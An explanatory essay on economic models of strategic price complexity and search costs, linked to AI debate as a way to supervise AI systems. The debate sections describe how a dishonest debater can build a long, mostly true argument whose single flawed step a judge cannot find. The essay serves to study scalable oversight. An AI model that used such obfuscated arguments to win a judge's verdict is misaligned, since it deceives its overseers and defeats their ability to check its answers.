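# Economic models of strategic price complexity and the cost of finding a flawed step in an AI debate

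## Hard-to-compare prices and hard-to-find errors

In economics, obfuscation is anything a seller does on purpose to make its price slower or harder to understand. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which wins. The two subjects have separate literatures, but in both, someone with limited time has to choose between rivals, and a rival may do better by using up that time.

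*A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) describes a customer who wants to know what a bank account will cost her each month. She has to read the charges for overdrafts, low balances, cash machines and wire transfers, guess how often she will run into each, and add it all up. Then she has to do the same at the next bank. Every charge may be listed accurately, but the bank controls how long she needs by deciding how complicated the list is. The time or effort a buyer spends to learn one seller's price is her search cost.

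Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, used a physics question in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019: when an ice cube with an air pocket inside melts in a glass of water where it was floating, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. Someone who has to defend "it rises" can still build a long chain of claims about volumes, weights and buoyancy, nearly all of them true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that for every physics question they studied, a debater could build a wrong argument in which almost any step the judge might pick would be correct. They saw no easy way to find the flawed step without reading every one.

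The evidence for that second case is thin. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the OpenAI physics debates as small-scale. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said her team had written and looked over a number of these arguments but had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works.

### How search costs keep prices up

Suppose two shops sell the same good. Each pays 10 to supply it, buyers will pay up to 20, and everyone can see both prices. If one shop charges 20, the other can charge 19 and take all the customers. The first then drops to 18, and the undercutting continues until both charge 10. In this model, two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit, but real sellers of similar goods usually make money. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. *Price search and obfuscation*, by Sara Ellison, reviews the usual explanations: the sellers' goods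 may differ, the sellers may collude, or buyers may have to work to find out what anyone charges.

*A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) showed how large an effect the last of these can have. In its model, many identical shops each set a price every period, and a buyer learns a shop's price only by visiting it. She can then buy or try another shop next period.

In this example, the numbers are the same as before, the first price is free to see, and each further one costs the buyer 1 in time and trouble. Suppose all shops charge 10 and one raises its price to 10.50. A customer already inside could save 0.50 by going elsewhere, but the search would cost her 1, so she buys. Every shop has the same incentive, so 10.50 becomes the going price. Shops can then raise it to 11, then 11.50, and so on up to 20, the price a monopolist would charge. If the search cost were a penny, the steps would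 be smaller but the final price would be the same.

Sara Ellison gives a short proof of this. Let s be the search cost and D(p) the quantity each buyer purchases at price p. The seller with the lowest price can always raise it by s/(2D(p)), or to the monopoly price if that is a smaller increase. This costs each customer at most s/2 in total, and no customer will pay s for another quote to save s/2. So no price below the monopoly price can last. The argument does not depend on the number of sellers.

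Diamond wrote that the exact price "rests heavily on several assumptions in the model", and he thought that if overcharging drove away future visitors, the price would settle somewhat lower, though still above cost. Ellison also objects that in the model the market jumps from one extreme to the other once there is even a tiny search cost, every shop charges the same price, and nobody shops around. In real markets, prices vary even for near-identical goods, and some people do hunt for bargains.

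The solution is to let buyers differ in what they know. Hal Varian did this in *A Model of Sales* (1980), and Dale Stahl combined the idea with search costs in 1989. Informed buyers know all the prices and take the lowest, while confused buyers choose a seller at random. If the two shops face 50 informed buyers and 50 confused ones, each shop can expect 25 confused buyers whatever it charges.

No fixed price is stable now. If both shops charge 20, either can cut its price by a penny and win all 50 informed buyers. Undercutting stops above the cost of 10, because a shop can instead charge 20 and sell only to its 25 confused buyers, earning 10 on each, or 250 in total. To earn 250 from 75 customers (the informed buyers plus its own confused ones), it needs a margin of 3.33, so it will never charge less than 13.33. But if its rival charges 13.33, it would rather return to 20. In equilibrium,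 each shop therefore plays a mixed strategy, meaning that it picks its price at random with set probabilities, here between 13.33 and 20, so that its rival can't reliably undercut it. This is one explanation of why shops hold sales at irregular times.

With these numbers, confused buyers pay about 15.49 on average, which is the mean posted price. Informed buyers get the lower of two draws and pay about 14.51 on average.

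A third shop changes the split in a way that matters later. Each shop now has fewer confused buyers to fall back on, but it is also less likely to be the cheapest, so it leans harder on the ones it has. The average posted price goes up, to about 16.05, while the informed buyers' price drops to about 13.95. Total profit stays at 500. More competition has helped the people who could already compare prices, and the others have paid for it. (This holds the number of confused buyers fixed, which is exactly what models of obfuscation do not do.)

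In Stahl's version, uninformed buyers can pay the search cost to get another quote. In equilibrium they all buy at the first shop they enter, because the highest price in the market stays just low enough that a second quote isn't worth the search cost. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that prices and profits in this model rise with the search cost. If no buyers are informed, the result is Diamond's monopoly price, and if all of them are, the price falls to the sellers' cost.

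So sellers as a group want search costs to be high, but an individual seller may have no reason to raise them. Ellison and Wolitzky ask why sellers who can collude to confuse buyers wouldn't just collude to fix the price. A theory of obfuscation therefore has to explain why a single seller would do it alone. In Bruce Carlin's 2009 model, each seller's complexity adds to the confusion of the whole market, and complexity rises with the number of sellers. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, a slow first visit discourages the buyer from making a second, and complexity falls once there are enough sellers.

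### Debate as a way to supervise AI

People can train an AI system by rewarding the answers they judge to be good, but this breaks down once they can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two debaters against each other. Both see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins the other loses. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

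"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second or third statement would have been sure of her answer but missed a fact that mattered. She doesn't have to hear the full case for and against every destination, because the debaters choose the one line of argument that decides the question.

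The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, training should push both debaters towards honesty, because a lie gives the opponent a way to win. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

One argument for debate is that a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and one test for primality. The same halving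 works on a long chain of reasoning, and its general form gives a theorem that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. This is a strong assumption, because Bob had to know which half was wrong in each of the twenty rounds. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in its 2025 research agenda that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games, the opposite of what was hoped in 2018.

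### Checking a step and finding the wrong one

The cost of checking a step in an argument is different from the cost of finding the flawed step, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the dishonest debater, who argues for a wrong answer, offers an argument with ten steps. The conclusion needs all ten, and exactly one is false. The checking cost is the one minute the judge needs to decide whether any given step is valid.

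The locating cost is the time it takes to find which of the ten steps is false, and it depends on what the debaters know. If the honest debater knows that step seven is false, she says so, and the judge spends a minute checking it. If she knows only that the conclusion is wrong, somebody has to check the steps one by one, which will take five or six minutes on average.

If an argument has ten steps, one of them flawed, and each takes a minute to check, a judge can find the flaw in at most ten minutes. With ten thousand steps, finding it by checking them one at a time takes more than eighty hours on average. If she checks only one step, chosen at random, she will find it sound 9,999 times out of 10,000. She would find it sound every time in an argument with no flaw, so she learns almost nothing from a single check. Barnes and Christiano call an argument like this obfuscated when neither debater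 can say which step fails.

A flawed step can also be easy to find but hard to check. The honest debater may know exactly which step to attack, but that step may rest on a measurement that takes a month to repeat.

Repeatedly halving an argument sometimes makes a flawed step easy to find. If somebody can tell whether the claim at the halfway mark is true, four questions are enough for ten steps and fourteen for ten thousand. In the prime-counting game Bob can tell, because by assumption he can count the primes himself. In the physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano found that at the early branching points it was unclear which half held the mistake. Letting the judge choose the half doesn't help. As Barnes explained to Filan, the judge would be guessing every time, and the method relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is.

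### Two questions about debaters and sellers

A debater may not gain from steps that are hard to check in the way that a seller gains from prices that are hard to compare, for at least two reasons. Sellers can all profit from confusion at once because the money comes from buyers, whereas in a zero-sum debate one side's gain is the other's loss. Also, a customer who takes the time to read a fee list learns the price, while a judge who takes the time to check one step learns only about that step.

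The other question is whether more debaters would make matters worse. Carlin's model and Ellison and Wolitzky's give different answers even for sellers, and in the example with three shops the answer depended on the buyer. Irving and colleagues discussed debates with more than two agents but ran no experiment on them.

The evidence comes in several kinds that are hard to combine. Market models prove results from assumptions about what buyers know and do, while laboratory and field studies of pricing test whether sellers and buyers behave that way. Research on debate includes theorems about what debaters and judges with limited computing power can achieve, and experiments with human and AI debaters. A result about sellers applies to debaters only if the mechanism behind it also operates in debate, so the mechanisms matter more here than the headline results.

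In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a call for research from August 2025, UK AISI asks how debate interacts with the incentives of an AI system that chooses what to reveal. It suggests tools from the economics of cheap talk (costless claims that nobody can verify), disclosure, persuasion and delegation, but not models of search costs. Its recommended reading on debate includes no application of Carlin's model or of Ellison and Wolitzky's. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried to apply them, since a short reading list leaves out a lot, but it does mean that the link between the two literatures is mostly an analogy for now.

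## How complex prices leave buyers uninformed in Carlin's model

In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, Carlin (2009) set out to explain why identical retail financial products sell at different prices, and why prices stay above cost even though many firms compete, and may even rise as more firms enter. He argues that firms make their prices complex, which stops some customers from learning what any firm charges. In his model, firms add complexity when competition increases.

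As in Varian's model, some buyers are informed and others are confused, but here the sellers' choices determine how many are confused. Each of n identical sellers picks a price and a level of complexity without knowing the others' choices. A confusion function maps the total complexity to the share of buyers who are confused. Confused buyers choose a seller at random, so each seller gets 1/n of them. Sellers pay nothing to add complexity.

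Chioveanu (2019), in *A More General Model of Price Complexity*, solves a version in which each price is either simple or complex. This restriction loses less than it seems to because, as she notes in an earlier draft, *A more general model of price complexity* (2018), Carlin's sellers can choose any level of complexity within a range but in equilibrium use only the highest and the lowest. She also notes that his confusion function is linear, so a complex price confuses the same number of buyers however complex the other prices are.

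In the earlier example, two shops pay 10 for a good and 100 buyers will each pay up to 20. If both prices are simple, every buyer is informed. Each shop that makes its price complex confuses 20 buyers, so at most 40 are confused.

The shops can't both settle on simple prices. If they did, every buyer would be informed, and undercutting would drive both prices down to 10 and leave no profit. One shop could then make its price complex and raise it to 20. It would confuse 20 buyers, sell to 10 of them and earn 100. The shops can't both settle on complex prices either, because a shop that has cut its price wants buyers to notice. So each shop randomises over complexity as well as price.

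### When a complex price pays

Suppose one of the two shops has chosen its price and is deciding whether to make it complex. A complex price would confuse 20 more buyers, and 10 of them would buy from this shop. If the shop is the cheaper of the two, all 20 would otherwise have bought from it, so it loses 10 sales. If it is the more expensive one, none would have bought from it, so it gains 10.

With n sellers, a seller that adds complexity gets 1/n of the newly confused buyers whatever it charges, and gives up all of them if it was the cheapest. Let F(p) be the probability that any one rival charges p or less. The chance that all n − 1 rivals charge more than p is then (1 − F(p))^(n−1), and complexity pays when

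(1 − F(p))^(n−1) < 1/n.

The left side is 1 at the lowest price in the market, so a seller charging that price keeps it simple. The left side is 0 at the highest price, so a seller charging that price makes it complex. There is a single cut-off between the two, and sellers keep prices below it simple and make prices above it complex.

A seller has reason to obfuscate even without any agreement with its rivals. An expensive shop has few informed customers to lose, and any buyer it confuses might choose it by chance. Its rivals benefit too, since they get the other confused buyers, but the shop doesn't need them to obfuscate in return.

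With two shops, the condition becomes 1 − F(p) < 1/2, so the cut-off is the median price and each shop makes its price complex half the time. By Chioveanu's formulas, simple prices range from 11.58 to 13.33 and average about 12.24, while complex prices range from 13.33 to 20 and average about 15.49. The shops are identical, so the same shop may have a simple low price one week and a complex high one the next.

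Real buyers may not respond to complexity as the model assumes. Kalayci's *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* (2015) found in laboratory markets that high-priced sellers chose complexity more often when simulated buyers followed Carlin's rule, but the evidence for this was weaker with human buyers.

### Adding sellers

At the cut-off price, (1 − F(p))^(n−1) equals 1/n. A seller therefore charges more than the cut-off with probability n^(−1/(n−1)), and any seller that does so makes its price complex. This probability is 0.50 with two sellers and 0.77 with ten.

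It rises because, as the number of sellers grows, the chance of being cheapest becomes concentrated on very low prices. With n sellers, each is the cheapest 1/n of the time on average. When there are two, a seller that charges the median price has that average chance, one half. With three, its chance is a quarter, below the average of a third. With ten, its chance is 1 in 512, compared with an average of 1 in 10. When there are many sellers, one with a middling price has almost no chance of winning the informed buyers, so it has little to lose by adding to the confusion.

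In equilibrium, every price a shop might choose earns the same profit, so its profit can be calculated from the highest price, 20. A shop charging 20 sells only to its share of the confused buyers. With two shops, the one charging 20 confuses 20 buyers itself, and its rival confuses another 20 half the time, so an average of 30 are confused. Half of them buy from the shop at a margin of 10, so it earns 150, and the two shops together earn 300. With n shops, total profit is M × (1 + (n − 1)q)/n, where q is the chance of a complex price and M is the most profit that could come from confused buyers (here 40 × 10 = 400).

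The table gives the results of a calculation from Chioveanu's linear case, still with 100 buyers of whom at most 40 can be confused.

| Sellers | Chance of a complex price | Average number of confused buyers | Average price confused buyers pay | Average price informed buyers pay | Average price over all buyers | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 14.68 | 12.58 | 13.00 | 300 |
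| 3 | 0.58 | 23 | 15.32 | 12.14 | 12.87 | 287 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 27 | 16.26 | 11.73 | 12.94 | 294 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 31 | 17.45 | 11.28 | 13.19 | 319 |

Chioveanu sets the sellers' cost at 0 and the buyers' limit at 1, so a profit of 300 here is 0.300 in her units. Her results for three, four and ten sellers are 0.287, 0.289 and 0.320. The last differs from the 0.319 that her formula gives, probably because of rounding.

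Adding a third seller slightly lowers the average price buyers pay, but with ten sellers they pay more on average than with two. The average stays within about 0.30 of 13 throughout, while the prices paid by each kind of buyer change much more. When the number of sellers rises from two to ten, an informed buyer pays 1.30 less, a confused buyer pays 2.77 more, and about 11 more people are confused.

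If exactly 40 buyers were confused whatever the sellers did, as in Varian's model, total profit would be 400 with any number of sellers. Buyers do better in Carlin's model because some sellers choose simple prices. That advantage shrinks as more sellers enter, and with 100 sellers total profit is about 382.

All this assumes that the maximum stays at 40 as sellers enter, so each complex price confuses 20 people when there are two sellers but only 4 when there are ten. Chioveanu reports that Carlin gives one example with a fixed maximum and another in which it falls as sellers enter. Profit is proportional to the maximum, so if the maximum fell from 40 to 30 between two sellers and ten, total profit would fall from 300 to 239 instead of rising. Chioveanu thinks a falling maximum is less realistic, and that people may choose more randomly when they have more options. *Price Complexity in Laboratory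 Markets*, a study by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, found that more competition generally reduced the harm from complex prices but didn't remove it.

The maximum number of uninformed buyers doesn't affect whether complexity is profitable. Suppose a course in personal finance halves that maximum, from 40 to 20. Prices fall and total profit halves, but sellers make their prices complex as often as before. A regulator who judged the course by counting complex price lists would think it had failed.

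### The shape of the confusion function

A linear confusion function is a strong assumption. Someone who has struggled through one bank's list of charges may find the next one easier because she has learned the jargon. Each further complex price then confuses fewer additional people than the last, and the function is concave. Or she may get through one list and give up at the second, so each further complex price confuses more additional people than the last, and the function is convex.

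Chioveanu's general model covers both cases with one number, β. Each additional complex seller confuses β times as many buyers as the one before, so the number of confused buyers is concave in the number of complex sellers when β is below 1, linear when β is 1 and convex when β is above 1. With two sellers, a maximum of 40 and β = 2, the first complex price confuses about 13 buyers and the second about 27. With β = 1/2, the first confuses about 27 and the second about 13.

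The effect on the sellers is easiest to see at the cut-off price. A shop charging this price is cheaper than a complex rival and dearer than a simple one. If the rival is complex, the shop would have sold to all the informed buyers, so making its own price complex loses it half of the second batch of confused buyers. If the rival is simple, the shop gains half of the first batch. The second batch is β times the size of the first, and at the cut-off the expected loss and gain must be equal:

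q × β = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/(1 + β).

So with two sellers, each is complex two-thirds of the time when β = 1/2, half the time in the linear case, and one-third of the time when β = 2. Chioveanu's formula for each seller's profit is G(2β + 1)/(2(β + 1)²), where G is the largest share of buyers who can be confused. With G = 0.4, this is 0.178 for β = 1/2 and 0.111 for β = 2, so the two shops together earn 356 and 222 respectively. Convexity makes sellers choose complexity less often because most of the confusion a shop adds then arises when its rival is already complex, and in that case the shop would have won those buyers on price.

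With n sellers, the chance of complexity in the linear case is r = n^(−1/(n−1)). In the general case, it is r/(1 + (β − 1)(1 − r)), which rises with n for every β and approaches 1 as n grows. Carlin's finding that competition increases complexity therefore doesn't depend on his linear function.

Its effect on buyers depends heavily on that function. In Chioveanu's figures, going from three sellers to ten raises total profit from 365 to 400 when β = 1/2, but lowers it from 169 to 64 when β = 2. In the ten-seller market with β = 2, each seller makes its price complex about 63% of the time, but on average only about 5 buyers in 100 are confused.

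When β is 2, most prices can be complex while few buyers are confused, because most of the confusion comes from the last few complex sellers. In a large market, a single simple price halves the number of confused buyers, and a second one halves it again. As the market grows, the share of sellers with simple prices falls towards zero, but their number rises. On average it is about 1.8 out of three, 3.7 out of ten and 8.7 out of a hundred. Confusion and profit therefore both disappear in the limit.

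In a large market with β = 1/2, one complex seller confuses half of the buyers who can be confused, and a second confuses half of the rest, so a few simple prices among many complex ones make almost no difference. In the linear case, the number of confused buyers is the maximum multiplied by the fraction of sellers who are complex, and that fraction approaches 1. In both cases profit ends up at its maximum.

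In the convex case, adding sellers may not reduce confusion much until there are a great many of them. If β is 1.2, Chioveanu's formula gives about 17 confused buyers with two sellers, 23 with ten and 16 with a hundred. In her simulations, confusion also rises before it falls for values of β between 1 and about 1.8. A regulator would therefore need to know how convex the function is before concluding that more sellers would help. She suggests estimating this from measures of complexity, such as the length of product descriptions, together with the share of customers who choose badly.

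### Buyers who avoid what they can't understand

Carlin's model assumes that confused buyers choose at random. This seems odd, because in equilibrium the complex prices are always the higher ones. A buyer who understood neither of two price lists, but could see that one was a single line and the other forty pages, should buy from the shop with the shorter list.

Chioveanu answers that buyers may not see how complex any one price list is. They learn from the news or from friends that a market is complicated, then decide whether they have time to look into it. Those who lack the time never find out, and they pick a seller at random or stay with their current one. This seems right for somebody who has never compared bank accounts, but it doesn't fit a shopper who is comparing two sellers' price lists.

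Edwards (2018) argues in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* that the evidence contradicts random choice. Among other studies, he cites a retail experiment by Homburg and colleagues in which people were less likely to buy complex promotions and associated them with higher and less fair prices.

His model has two sellers and lets a share d of the confused buyers go to the simpler one, while the rest still choose at random. In the two-shop example above, where each complex price confuses 20 buyers, each shop then sets a complex price with probability (1 − d)/2. If half the confused buyers go to the simpler shop, each shop's price is complex a quarter of the time instead of half, and total profit falls from 300 to 175. (These figures are calculated from his formulas.) The buyers who avoid complexity also help the others, because more people can compare prices when they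 are simpler.

Even so, complexity disappears only if every confused buyer avoids complex prices. When both prices in this example are simple, nobody is confused and the shops earn nothing, so either shop would gain from even a few buyers who choose at random.

Oddly, the incentive to make prices complex can disappear sooner if some buyers are always confused. Edwards gives an example in which 75 of 100 buyers are informed when both prices are simple, 50 when one is complex and 25 when both are. With two simple prices, a shop charging the top price sells to half of the 25 confused buyers, or 12.5. If it makes its price complex, 50 buyers are confused, but a share d of them go to its rival and the shop gets half of the rest. Once d reaches one half, the shop sells to no more than 12.5 buyers this way, so both shops keep their prices simple.

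In general, let I0, I1 and I2 be the shares of buyers who are informed when neither price, one price or both prices are complex. The chance that a seller keeps its price simple is

(I1 − I2 + d(1 − I1))/(I0 − I2),

or 1 if that comes out higher. I0 is in the denominator, so a policy that informs more buyers when prices are simple can make sellers more complex. Take Edwards's example with d at one half, and suppose that a campaign raises I0 from 75% to 100% but does nothing for buyers who face a complex price. Each shop now makes its price complex a third of the time. By his formulas, total profit goes from 250 to about 417, and the average buyer pays 14.17 where she used to pay 12.50. The campaign has made simple prices less profitable without making complex ones any less confusing.

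The order in which sellers choose price and complexity also matters. A shop can change a price in a day, but it may take months to replace a complicated website. When Edwards lets sellers fix their complexity first and set prices afterwards, the simpler shop charges more on average. It can count on the buyers who avoid complexity, so it has less reason to cut its price for the informed ones. The link between simple prices and low ones, which made choosing at random look like a mistake, therefore depends on sellers setting price and complexity at the same time. In the same example, both shops choose complexity as long as no more than half of the confused buyers avoid it. Even if all of them do, each shop still chooses complexity half the time.

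Gu and Wenzel (2020), in *Curbing Obfuscation*, change a more basic assumption of Carlin's model, which is that a seller can leave a buyer unable to compare any prices by making its own price complex. In their model, a complex price confuses the buyer only about that seller's offer. She won't buy an offer she doesn't understand, so if she understands none, she buys nothing.

A shop in such a market can gain from obfuscating, even though complexity drives customers away, because it leads the rival to charge more. Suppose complexity costs next to nothing and one shop makes its price so complex that half the buyers can't follow it. Its rival now has 50 buyers who understand only the rival's price, and can earn 500 by charging them 20. The rival won't charge less than 15, because at 15 it earns only 500 even if it sells to everybody. The complex shop can charge 15 itself, sell to the 50 people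 who understand both prices, and earn 250. Had it stayed simple, both shops would have earned nothing. So one shop is simple and the other complex, and the simple one charges more and earns more. According to Gu and Wenzel, the evidence on whether simpler sellers charge more is mixed.

Gu and Wenzel also extend the model to any number of sellers, and find that one is simple while all the others choose the same level of complexity. That level falls as more sellers enter, which they contrast with Carlin's result. A complex seller profits from a buyer only if the buyer understands none of the other complex offers, and this becomes less likely the more of them there are. At some point the extra confusion earns the seller less than it costs to create.

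This result depends on complexity being costly to sellers. If it were free, each complex seller would do best by confusing half the buyers, however many sellers there were. Buyers would still gain from more sellers entering. As the cost of complexity approaches zero, the revenue formulas give total revenue approaching 750 with two sellers, 500 with three and about 11 with ten. The total is so low with ten sellers because almost every buyer then understands at least two offers, which is enough to make sellers compete for her.

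In Carlin's model, extra sellers harm buyers because confusion about one offer spreads to all the others. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, where buyers spend time learning prices one at a time, sellers make their prices less complex once there are enough of them.

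## How a slow first search deters a second in Ellison and Wolitzky's models

A shop doesn't obviously gain by making a customer wait for a price. Once she hears the price, she has lost that time whether she buys or not. If another hour of shopping would be just as burdensome as the last, the wait shouldn't affect whether she tries another shop. That should depend only on whether the next shop is likely to be cheaper by enough to justify the hour.

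Ellison and Wolitzky give two reasons why a slow first search might deter a shopper from a second, and build a separate model on each. She may be running out of free time, so that each hour of shopping is harder to spare than the one before. Or she may not know how long it usually takes to get a price, so a long wait at one shop leads her to expect long waits at the others.

Both models, like Carlin's, explain why a seller would obfuscate on its own, but Ellison and Wolitzky consider his explanation fairly straightforward. His buyers see only the market's overall complexity, so extra complexity from one seller has the same effect as a smaller increase by every seller. In Ellison and Wolitzky's models, a delay affects only the buyers who visit the seller that causes it, and they learn of it only after they arrive.

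### Buyers who run short of time

Several sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. A share μ of buyers are informed and know every price. The others are uninformed and have to visit a seller to learn its price. They choose which sellers to visit at random and can go back to an earlier one at no cost.

Each visit takes time τ + t. The unavoidable part, τ, might be the drive to a store or the time a web page takes to load. The seller chooses the delay, t. An online shop can put more screens between the product and the final price, and a showroom manager can tell staff to chat with customers before quoting a price. For now, delay costs the seller nothing.

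A buyer who has spent a total time x shopping bears a cost g(x). The function g is convex, so each extra minute adds more to the cost than the one before. This follows from the standard assumption that people value free time more when they have less of it left. A referee suggested to Ellison and Wolitzky that buyers might also commit the sunk-cost fallacy and try to keep the total down even after they have spent part of it. If shopping gets easier with practice, g could instead be concave, and a seller would then discourage a second visit by making the first one quick.

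Let V(p) be the amount that a buyer who has found price p can expect to gain from one more visit, and V(∞) what a first visit is worth to a buyer who has no price yet. The equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions:

entry: E[g(τ + t)] ≤ V(∞)

stopping: E[g(2τ + t + t₀) − g(τ + t₀)] ≥ V(p₀)

Here p₀ and t₀ are the price and delay at the seller she has visited, and E averages over the delays she might meet at another. If the entry condition fails, a first visit isn't worthwhile and uninformed buyers stay at home. If the stopping condition fails, the buyer visits a second seller.

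The stopping condition has to hold for every seller. The seller with the highest price never sells to informed buyers, and if its uninformed visitors went on to a second seller, they would find a lower price and buy there, leaving it with no sales. It therefore delays its visitors long enough to keep them. A cheaper seller can keep its visitors with the same delay, and it has no reason to let them go because delaying them costs it nothing. So every uninformed buyer visits one seller and buys from it, as in Stahl's model.

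### How delay pushes up the top price

This example applies Ellison and Wolitzky's formulas to a market with two sellers, where each buyer will pay up to 1 for one unit and 30% of buyers are informed. The cost of spending time x on shopping is g(x) = x + x²/2, and the unavoidable part of each visit takes time τ = 0.10.

Suppose at first that sellers can't add any delay. A first visit costs the buyer 0.105 and a second costs another 0.115. The highest price is 0.414, the point at which a second visit would save the buyer 0.115 on average, exactly what it costs. The lowest price is 0.223, and uninformed buyers pay 0.299 on average.

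A seller charging 0.414 would lose its visitors if it raised its price any further. But if it also adds a delay of 0.02, its visitors will have used up 0.12 of their time instead of 0.10, so a second visit would cost them 0.117. The seller can then charge 0.002 more and they will still buy. It had no informed buyers to lose, so its profit goes up.

Ellison and Wolitzky call this a double deviation because the seller has to raise its price and lengthen its delay together. Its visitors would leave if it only raised its price, and the delay earns nothing by itself. The same move works at any top price below 1, so the only stable top price is 1, the price a monopolist would charge. Diamond's sellers also raised their prices in small steps up to the monopoly price, but they needed no delay because they all charged the same price. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, informed buyers make prices vary,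 so a seller needs the delay to keep visitors from looking elsewhere.

With N sellers and a top price of 1, the chance that a seller charges p or less is

F(p) = 1 − [((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) × (1/p − 1)]^(1/(N−1)).

In the example, prices now range from 0.538 to 1. Uninformed buyers pay 0.722 on average, up from 0.299, and informed buyers pay 0.648, up from 0.268, even though nobody can delay them. Sellers that add no delay also gain, because their visitors expect delays elsewhere.

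A buyer who finds a price of 1 would save 0.278 on average by making a second visit. If all sellers use the same delay and each visit takes x in total, a second visit costs g(2x) − g(x), or x + 1.5x², which is at least 0.278 when x is 0.211 or more. A first visit is also worth 0.278, because a buyer facing a price of 1 is no better off than one with no price. It costs x + x²/2, which is at most 0.278 when x is 0.247 or less. For buyers to make a first visit but not a second, a visit must therefore take between 0.211 and 0.247, including a seller delay of 0.111 to 0.147.

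The good is worth 1 to an uninformed buyer. With obfuscation, she keeps between 0 and about 0.045 of that after subtracting the price and the value of her time. She would keep 0.596 without obfuscation.

Ellison and Wolitzky stress that g needs only a slight curve for this to happen. Even if the longest possible delay made a second visit only slightly more costly, the top price would still rise to 1. But this result requires sellers to pursue very small gains. In the example, a delay of 0.02 brings in 0.002 from each of the 35% of buyers who visit the seller, or 0.0007 in all. If the delay cost the seller more than that, the seller wouldn't add it.

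### Cheaper search, more informed buyers and more sellers

Suppose a better website design halves τ, from 0.10 to 0.05. If sellers couldn't add delay, the average price that uninformed buyers pay would fall from 0.299 to 0.140. If they can add delay, a visit still has to take between 0.211 and 0.247, so the possible delays rise by 0.05, to between 0.161 and 0.197, and prices don't change.

Ellison and Wolitzky prove in general that when the unavoidable part of search gets quicker, the range of delays moves up and the price distribution doesn't change. The improvement never worsens the range of outcomes open to uninformed buyers, but they may gain nothing from it, and in the example they gain nothing as long as all sellers use the same delay. Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that longer delays completely offset the improvement in practice, since data from online retailing suggest that search still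 works fairly well for at least some buyers.

If τ were above 0.211, a first visit would be slow enough to deter a second even if sellers did nothing to lengthen it. If τ were above 0.247, a first visit wouldn't be worth making at these prices.

When more buyers are informed, sellers compete harder on price but also delay their visitors longer. If the informed share rises from 30% to 50%, the average price that uninformed buyers pay falls from 0.722 to 0.549. A buyer who has found a price of 1 then expects to save 0.451 elsewhere, so sellers need a longer delay to deter her from searching again, and visits last between 0.308 and 0.379. She can still be better off, because the most she can keep rises from 0.045 to 0.095.

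Increasing the number of sellers has the opposite effect on delay. The table gives the calculation for different numbers of sellers, assuming that 30% of buyers are informed and that the delay is the same at every seller.

| Sellers | Average price uninformed buyers pay | Average price informed buyers pay | Value of a second visit after finding a price of 1 | Shortest possible visit | Longest possible visit |
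|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.278 | 0.211 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.588 | 0.252 | 0.195 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.498 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.369 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 0.147 |

As in Varian's model, the price that uninformed buyers pay rises with the number of sellers. With more sellers, a visitor who has found a price of 1 has less to gain from leaving, because the next seller will probably be expensive too, so a shorter delay is enough to keep her. A first visit is also worth less, so buyers will put up with less delay before deciding to stay at home.

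So visits get shorter because buyers gain less from shopping around. Uninformed buyers don't benefit, since the most they can keep falls from 0.045 with two sellers to 0.017 with ten. With about 19 sellers and τ at 0.10, the unavoidable part of a visit is enough to deter a second one, so no seller needs to add delay.

Ellison and Wolitzky prove that delay falls as sellers are added, but only above some threshold number of sellers, which they don't calculate, and only for equilibria in which all sellers use the same delay. In the example, delay starts to fall with the third seller. They also point out that a monopolist has no reason to delay its customers, because they can't buy elsewhere. Obfuscation therefore appears when a second seller enters and eventually shrinks as more arrive.

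In Carlin's model, sellers respond to new rivals by adding complexity, because complexity turns informed buyers into confused ones. Sellers in Ellison and Wolitzky's models can't change who is informed. They can only use a delay to stop a visitor from leaving for another seller, and she has little reason to leave when nearly every seller charges a high price.

### When delay costs the seller something

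If delay is free, the model does not determine which sellers use it. All sellers may delay their visitors equally, or only the expensive ones may. In a 2009 draft, Ellison and Wolitzky look at equilibria in which each seller uses the shortest delay that keeps its visitors from leaving. The cheapest sellers then need no delay, because their visitors have little to gain by leaving. Above some price, the delay rises with the price.

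In the two-seller example with τ = 0.10, this means a seller needs to add delay only when it charges more than about 0.89, which happens about 14% of the time. The average visit takes about 0.145, well below the 0.211 that sellers need when they all use the same delay. But a visit to a seller charging 1 takes about 0.79, which costs the buyer about 1.1, more than the good is worth to her. In the model, she can't leave before she hears the price.

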